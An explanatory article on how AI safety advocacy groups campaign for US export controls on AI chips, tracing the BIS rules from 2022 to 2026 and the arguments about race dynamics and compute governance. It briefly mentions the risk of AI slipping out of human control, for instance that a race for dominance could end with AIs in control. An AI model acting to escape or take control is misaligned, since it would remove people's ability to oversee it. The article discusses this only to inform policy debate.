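# AI safety advocates' campaigns for chip export controls and compute security

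## What are AI chip export controls, and which safety groups campaign on them?

AI chip export controls are US government rules that bar companies from selling the most powerful AI processors to China and certain other countries, or require a license for each sale. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised it repeatedly since, usually tightening it but sometimes loosening it. Officials say the rules are meant to protect national security by keeping China's military and surveillance agencies from using the best American computing technology.

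Several of the groups that lobby for stricter controls work on AI mainly because they fear that advanced systems could do harm on a very large scale, through misuse or a loss of human control. They have asked the US government to allow fewer chip sales to China, to check where exported chips end up, and to protect the data centers that hold leading models. This has put them on the same side as China hawks (politicians and analysts who want a tougher policy toward China) and against Nvidia, which designs most of the chips.

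### The chips and the companies behind them

A large AI model is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a computer runs text through it, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across trillions of words. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so a chip can do many of them at the same time. An ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions very quickly, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for video games, which need the same kind of arithmetic.

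Even so, a single chip would need more than a thousand years to train a leading model, so developers link tens of thousands of them and run them for months. Running a trained model also takes computing power, or *compute*, because the model has to go through its weights again for roughly every word it produces. A developer's stock of chips therefore limits how many customers it can serve and how long a model can work on a hard problem. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch weights from its own memory, often limits how fast a model runs. Training depends heavily on the speed of the links between chips. Both properties matter for export controls because chip designers have repeatedly found ways to stay within the limits the rules measured while still meeting customers' needs.

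Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD is a distant second, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so its H200 is made by TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Newcomers are rare because each stage requires decades of know-how and very expensive facilities.

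This narrow supply chain makes controls easier for a government to enforce, since it has only a handful of sellers to supervise. US law also applies to chips from Taiwanese factories, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign plants make with American technology or software.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It gets this authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill.

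An exporter first calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. TPP is the number of operations the chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations when the numbers are shorter, so the formula gives the same score to a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. Since late 2023, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a license for export to China, and a chip with a lower score can also need one if it packs its performance into a small area of silicon.

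The next step is to check the buyer's location and ownership. China, including Hong Kong, is in "Country Group D:5", the regulators' list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau the same way. An exporter also needs a license to supply a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, such as in Europe. BIS (2026) issued guidance on this in May.

How close a license requirement comes to a ban depends on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses applications by default, and few companies bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review", BIS and other departments weigh each application on its merits. Much of the dispute over chip exports since 2025 has been about which policy should apply to which chips.

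BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of companies and institutions that need a license even for American goods far less sensitive than AI chips. Its weakness is that a blacklisted company may have subsidiaries that aren't on the list. In September 2025 BIS expanded the restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, but in November it suspended the expansion for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027.

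### US policy from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed license requirements on advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. The equipment mattered because China would not need Nvidia's chips if it could make its own. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the rules cut off Chinese access to chips such as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. The rules restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips were high enough, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

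A year later BIS closed that route with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test measured only arithmetic performance, not the links. It took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The H20 was weak at training, but it ran finished models well because it had fast memory, which the rule did not count.

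In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It expanded chip controls into a worldwide licensing system and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Allies would get chips freely, most other countries would get limited numbers, and adversaries would get none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement.

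In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, it let sales resume, and in August it announced it would take 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the chip.

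On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, measured by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into force on January 15. For customers in China or Macau, it moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

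To qualify for the easier review, the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer for chips as a result, and that its shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample before export. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a powerful new model that Nvidia built for China alone would not qualify. Because the easier review covers only exports from the United States, chips from Taiwan must enter the United States first, where the government takes its share through a 25% import tariff.

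Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, then held up the purchases. The first H200s arrived only in August 2026, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne.

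Two days later BIS dealt with a gap that had existed from the start. The controls covered selling chips but not renting them, so a Chinese developer that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in a third country. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

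The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a developer needs to train a leading model. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

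The same rule adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires it. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with helping to draft the rule.

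As of early December 2026, a Chinese company has almost no lawful way to buy a Blackwell chip. It could buy an H200 if both governments agreed and Nvidia resumed shipments, and it can rent a modest number of chips abroad without anyone needing a license. BIS can change these rules without a vote in Congress and without consulting the public first. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. Anyone who wants lasting controls therefore has reason to want them in a statute, and much of the campaigning has focused on bills.

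### The campaigners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has taken a position on nearly every major development in chip export controls. While the Diffusion Rule was being prepared, ARI asked for a strong version that would cover model weights as well as chips. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army: "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI." ARI welcomed the rule when it came out, but wanted it to do more about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In April 2025 it urged the administration to restrict the H20, then applauded the restriction when it came. ARI's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* later backed a bill to give American buyers priority access to advanced chips.

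The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund has endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips. Its endorsement focuses on smuggling and does not mention extinction. The Action Fund cites an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, that were smuggled into China in 2024. As examples of harm, it gives missile simulations by the Chinese military and the surveillance of Uyghurs.

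The Alliance for Secure AI is a newer group that focuses on public opinion. In February 2026 its head, Brendan Steinhauser, wrote to the Senate with Carson and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. They asked for a law that would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power (Carson, McGuire and Steinhauser, 2026, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*). Nine months later, BIS acted on rented computing power without such a law.

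| Group | Aim | Kind of work | Position on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Public-interest policy on AI and other new technologies | Lobbying, press statements, open letters | Strict limits on chips for China; supported the Diffusion Rule, the H20 ban and the GAIN AI Act |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Reducing large-scale risks from AI | Lobbying | Endorses the Chip Security Act |
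| Alliance for Secure AI | Warning the public about advanced AI | Media and public campaigns | Wants controls on remote access, in the letter from Carson and colleagues |
| Encode | Laws to protect the public from AI harms; began as a youth movement | Lobbying, organizing young people | Chips are secondary to its work on AI safety laws, especially in the states |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Managing the security risks of advanced AI | Research and policy advice | Its researchers have studied chip smuggling and proposed location verification |

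Other parts of the safety movement give chip exports little attention. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior, work that doesn't include trade policy. PauseAI, which organizes protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, aim their main demands at anyone building superhuman systems, including American companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, does consider chips important, but it wants an international agreement to monitor them everywhere, in the United States as much as in China.

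## Why do people worried about AI catastrophe want fewer chips sold to China?

Safety advocates give several reasons for limiting chip sales to China, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. The most common is that the further behind Chinese developers are, the longer American developers can spend making their systems safe. Other reasons concern how many organizations can build the most powerful systems, what an army or a terrorist group could do with them, and which country gets them first. All of these reasons depend on the idea that a government can control chips much more easily than software or research.

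### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out that idea in detail. The group included researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rated each on how easily a government could detect it, deny it to someone, measure it, and control its supply.

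Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so its owner needs an industrial building, heavy cooling and a large grid connection. Access to chips is also easy to deny, because whoever holds a chip can stop anyone else from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, which anyone can copy freely. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but they have no good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, only a few companies can supply the chips. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties and gave no other input a "high" on any.

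They also explained why a government might want to act before a model exists. A single copy of a finished model runs on fairly few chips, so officials would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or spies can steal the weights. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any release. Training a leading model still takes a large data center, so training is the easier stage to notice and stop.

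Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controlling compute has limits. Finding a data center does not reveal what is running in it. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, some dangerous specialized systems need little compute, and a country under controls has a reason to build its own supply. The group also disagreed among themselves about which policies would be desirable. They explained how a government could limit a rival's compute but did not settle whether the United States should limit China's.

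Some advocates want the ability to control chips before they have decided how to use it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates had backed export controls, among other measures, because they "preserve optionality" when stronger policies seemed out of reach. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that tracking chips would help catch smugglers and help inspectors monitor a future international pause. Other advocates see chips as leverage in negotiations.

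### More time for safety work

Amodei explained the argument about time in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can risk slowing down, and opponents of American safety laws are right that China would use the delay to pull ahead. With a two-year lead, American developers could spend perhaps six months on safety and still stay ahead.

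A country can gain a lead in AI by developing it faster, which leaves less time to be careful, or by slowing its rival. Amodei favors export controls because they widen America's lead without making its developers hurry, though he conceded that the plan "may be futile."

The plan depends heavily on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. If those systems arrive much later, China may have its own chips by the time a lead would be useful.

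The underlying idea is older than the export controls. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents it as a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

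A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. How careful it is depends only on the enmity and on the gap, Δ, between its capability and that of the second team:

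*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The second team would therefore cut, the leader would have to cut in response, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.25. To win then, the second team would have to drop to 0.05. Winning would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2), so it would have no reason to cut further. The leader would win with a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster.

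| Gap between first and second team | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Doubling the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 75% to 50%, and halving the enmity has the same effect. A policy that doubled both the gap and the enmity from their values in the bottom row would leave the risk at 50%. This is one way to express the objection that export controls feed an arms race.

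These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a single finish line, after which the winner's success or failure settles everything, and that precautions always slow a team down. But Alexander estimates that the main American safety bills of 2025 would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model, so a company could comply even with hardly any lead. On the other hand, the model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Governments have sometimes talked that way, as with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

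The bigger difficulty is that the gap that counts in the model is between the first and second teams, whoever they are. If both are American, pushing a Chinese developer further back in third place changes nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely with one another, so a lead over China gives them time only if something also restrains them at home. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable can bind the United States and China.

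### Do developers with a lead slow down?

Anthropic advocates export controls and has also published rules on when it would hold back its own models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach certain levels of capability before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now starts from a lower level of safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

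Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons. Some safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers would probably require government help. Official policy had also shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in Washington. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

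Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The earlier policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on its models' risks. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

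The new policy partly fits the theory, because it makes extra caution depend on being ahead. But Anthropic also has to be ahead of its American rivals, as the title of City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* suggests, and export controls don't hold those rivals back. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

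Regulation of that kind has been slow to come. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws with Anthropic's support, but Amodei describes them as transparency laws. They require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to use their lead for further testing. Amodei has since called for mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. If Congress passed such a law, American companies could slow down together, and the argument for a lead over China would be much more convincing.

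The length of the lead also matters. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said China was only months behind the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei's example used six months, a quarter of a two-year lead, but a quarter of a six-month lead is only about six weeks.

So far, export controls may have made it easier for American developers to be cautious, but there is little sign that developers or the federal government have used the US lead over China to take more precautions.

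### Fewer developers to coordinate

A race with fewer teams is also safer in the model, because the top two are less likely to be close together. If enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Amodei made a less formal version of this argument at Davos in January 2026. He said that without chip sales to China, the race would be "a question of competition between me and Demis," and that he was very confident he and Hassabis could work it out. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* quotes the remark. The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* compares the policy to nuclear nonproliferation, on the grounds that the risk to everyone is lower when fewer people control powerful AI.

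This argument looks weaker in numbers than it does in the analogy. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In the same version of the model, going from five teams to four lowers the risk only from 83% to 80%. Advocates' real aim is to remove the one competitor that American law cannot reach, which matters more if, as Amodei thinks, an agreement with China is unlikely. He guessed that voluntary commitments between the two countries might make things 10% safer, and that neither would give up the technology without far stronger evidence of danger than anyone had produced.

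*Export Controls Are AI Safety* also concedes that people who agree there should be fewer developers may disagree about which ones. A Chinese researcher has good reason to see the controls as a decision about who wins and who loses, even though an American researcher may regard them as a global safety measure.

### Military use, repression and terrorism

A country's stock of chips also limits how many copies of a model it can run at once. Amodei imagines a "country" of 100 million AI geniuses in a data center, with 10 million assigned to weapons research and another 10 million to making drones. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Controls could therefore limit the Chinese military even if a Chinese company matched the best American model.

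Amodei also worries about repression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes an essay in which he names tools that autocrats could use against their own citizens, including swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and years of personalized propaganda. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

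Chip controls address some of these dangers much better than others. Running millions of AI workers takes an enormous number of chips, but Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized military systems may need few. The cost of any given ability also falls, by roughly fourfold a year in Amodei's estimate. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.6 million three years later. Limits on chips can delay a government's access to a particular ability, but they are unlikely to prevent it for long.

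In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry more about "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They believe that large powers can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to deny them the means.

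Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, which is also physical, scarce and hard to produce. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and infer that a group with few chips would have much weaker AI. Sellers would need licenses that identify each chip and its recipient, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

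The comparison with uranium has a serious weakness. A state needs more uranium for every bomb, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them for nothing and run them on relatively few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem, and say that publicly releasing a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. Chip controls would therefore do little against terrorists unless governments also prevented such models from being released or stolen.

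This argument is about terrorist groups and small pariah states, so it does not single out China either. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop chip smuggling into China, but they also want the United States to encourage China to guard its own chips, much as it helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Which country builds superintelligence first

Many safety advocates also hope that a democracy will be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Alexander argues that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously will not want dictators to have it. Amodei thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants a coalition of democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He says export controls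 have played a major part in the current American lead.

This argument claims that a democracy would use superintelligence better, because courts, elections and a free press limit what its leaders can do, and that it would also build it more safely. These claims need separate support. If nobody can control the system, it makes no difference whether a democracy built it, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a race for dominance could end with the AIs in control.

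Amodei has doubts about the first claim as things stand. He thinks AI could let a government get around existing democratic safeguards, so he wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. A lead would be much less reassuring if it came before those protections. He also does not think it would be safe to entrust powerful AI entirely to governments or to companies, his own industry included.

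The claim about safer development has less support. The case against Chinese developers is mostly that American law cannot bind them, which does not show that they would be careless. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, which supports the controls, calls it "ridiculous" to think that China would take no precautions without Western help. It also finds no clear safety reason to hold back current Chinese models, and suggests that the United States could refuse to sell chips while giving Chinese companies broad, monitored access to rented compute.

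Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Amodei about how large a lead the United States should seek. Amodei wants chip controls that leave China well behind. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, because China could see the project from space and would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They want chip controls to keep AI away from rogue actors while the major powers restrain each other.

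## How did safety-minded researchers and funders shape the first controls?

Several officials who designed the October 2022 controls came from a Georgetown University research center that got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. Some had published proposals for controlling chip technology before they took office. The evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe produced the policy is much weaker. The officials mostly gave military reasons, and the first Trump administration had already used similar measures against Chinese companies. The center's researchers had also advised against a general ban on selling AI chips to China.

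### The research and who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them consider AI one of the most urgent problems.

The foundation gave $55 million before the 2019 launch of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another $42 million in 2021, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

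The Commerce Department was then asking for advice on which emerging technologies to control. In a January 2019 letter, Matheny (2019) told it that software was a poor target because it is easy to copy and hard to define. He considered chipmaking machines a good one because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of them, a single set of the latest lithography equipment cost $120 million, and the machines were too large and fragile to smuggle unnoticed.

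Matheny advised against controlling AI chips themselves for the time being, because China would respond by making its own. His example was China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors, China used a local design, and the TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained about as much, along with experience.

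In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET paper, Flynn (2020) argued that controls on AI chips could work later if the United States first stopped China from buying the machines used to make them. Without that step, Flynn expected the controls to help China's chip industry grow.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, developed this sequence into a detailed plan. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment and certain materials, so that it had to keep importing its best chips. They would then deny advanced chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centers and organizations involved in human rights abuses, while letting ordinary companies keep buying them. Khan saw a commercial reason for this exception, since Chinese private buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and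 allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year in subsidies that Beijing gave its own industry.

Most of Khan's argument concerns weapons, surveillance and secure supplies. Khan raises the worry about unsafe AI mainly in a one-page proposal to record who buys AI chips, and how many. Governments could then cut off developers who were building AI unsafely in ways that might start "a race to the bottom". Safety advocates make a similar argument about racing today, but Khan applied it to particular developers whose conduct was dangerous and did not propose it as a reason to hold back the whole Chinese industry.

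The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study how AI could strengthen American security, was reaching similar conclusions. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and it was not entirely independent of CSET, since Matheny was a member. Its 2021 report called for export controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment", as the law firm MassPoint PLLC quotes it.

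The circle of people working on the subject was small. Three Oxford researchers, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), published *Export Controls in the Age of AI* in a magazine for military and foreign policy specialists. They later worked with Khan and others on *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for influencing AI. In it, they thanked Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

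### From think tanks to the White House

The Wire China (2025), a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about what happened next. By 2021 Matheny and Khan had joined the Biden administration, along with two other CSET scholars, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission and now campaigns for tighter controls, had also joined. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

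Superiors had told them as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out the options.

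Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore covered his White House pay, although Open Philanthropy had funded the center he came from.

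President Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Officials then spent months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join, but they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100. Matheny left the White House in June. In August, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the episode made the controls more urgent but did not cause them. The administration told Nvidia about new license requirements that month and published the full rules in October.

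### What the rules took from the papers

The October rules most clearly resemble Khan's work in their limits on chipmaking. They restricted equipment and American help for Chinese factories that could make processors of the 16-nanometer generation or better. Khan had analyzed this threshold, among others, and expected it to be highly effective in the medium or long term at little cost to equipment makers. Lawfare describes similar limits for memory factories, and a ban on exporting anything American to China for use in developing or producing chipmaking equipment. Khan had suggested controls on the lasers and mirrors inside the most advanced lithography machines for the same purpose.

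On several other points, the government went further than he had advised or did less.

| Issue | Khan's proposal, January 2021 | US policy from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories | Refuse licenses by default | Refused licenses by default |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies | Keep selling, but record the buyers | Refused licenses by default |
| Cooperation with allies | Act together with other producing countries, or not at all | Acted alone; Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023 |
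| Chips made abroad with American technology | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly, if allies would not cooperate | Applied the rule from the start |
| Rented computing power | Check large customers and require licenses where needed | Not covered by the October 2022 rules |

Of the controls, the ban on selling AI chips to any Chinese company surprised the industry most and has the least support in the CSET papers. Khan's exception for civilian buyers would have been difficult to enforce because Beijing encourages companies and the military to share technology, which is probably one reason officials dropped it.

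The rules did meet Flynn's condition that equipment controls should accompany chip controls. In September 2022, when only the letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD were public, critics said that Washington was giving Chinese chip designers the customers they had never been able to win from Nvidia. Matheny had made much the same objection in 2019. Allen replied in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that, under the October rules, Chinese designers might find customers but would have trouble finding an advanced factory to make their chips.

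### Did effective altruists drive the policy?

In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis called longtermists "key players" in the October decision. Longtermists, many of them effective altruists, consider it a moral priority to protect people who will live far in the future. Davis went further in a second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. He pointed out that senior White House officials had written and spoken, while at CSET, about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

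Those careers and publications are documented and are good evidence of influence. Davis went further in saying "directed," an inference from the similarity between what people had written and what the government did. The similarity is close for equipment, but CSET had published advice to keep selling AI chips to civilian customers.

The policy also had strong support from people with no connection to effective altruism. The first Trump administration restricted Huawei in 2019 but found that the company could still get chips from foreign factories. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of ASML's best machines. McGuire told The Wire China that this had shown his colleagues "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off." In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra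 on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra also traced the conflict to the administration's measures against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

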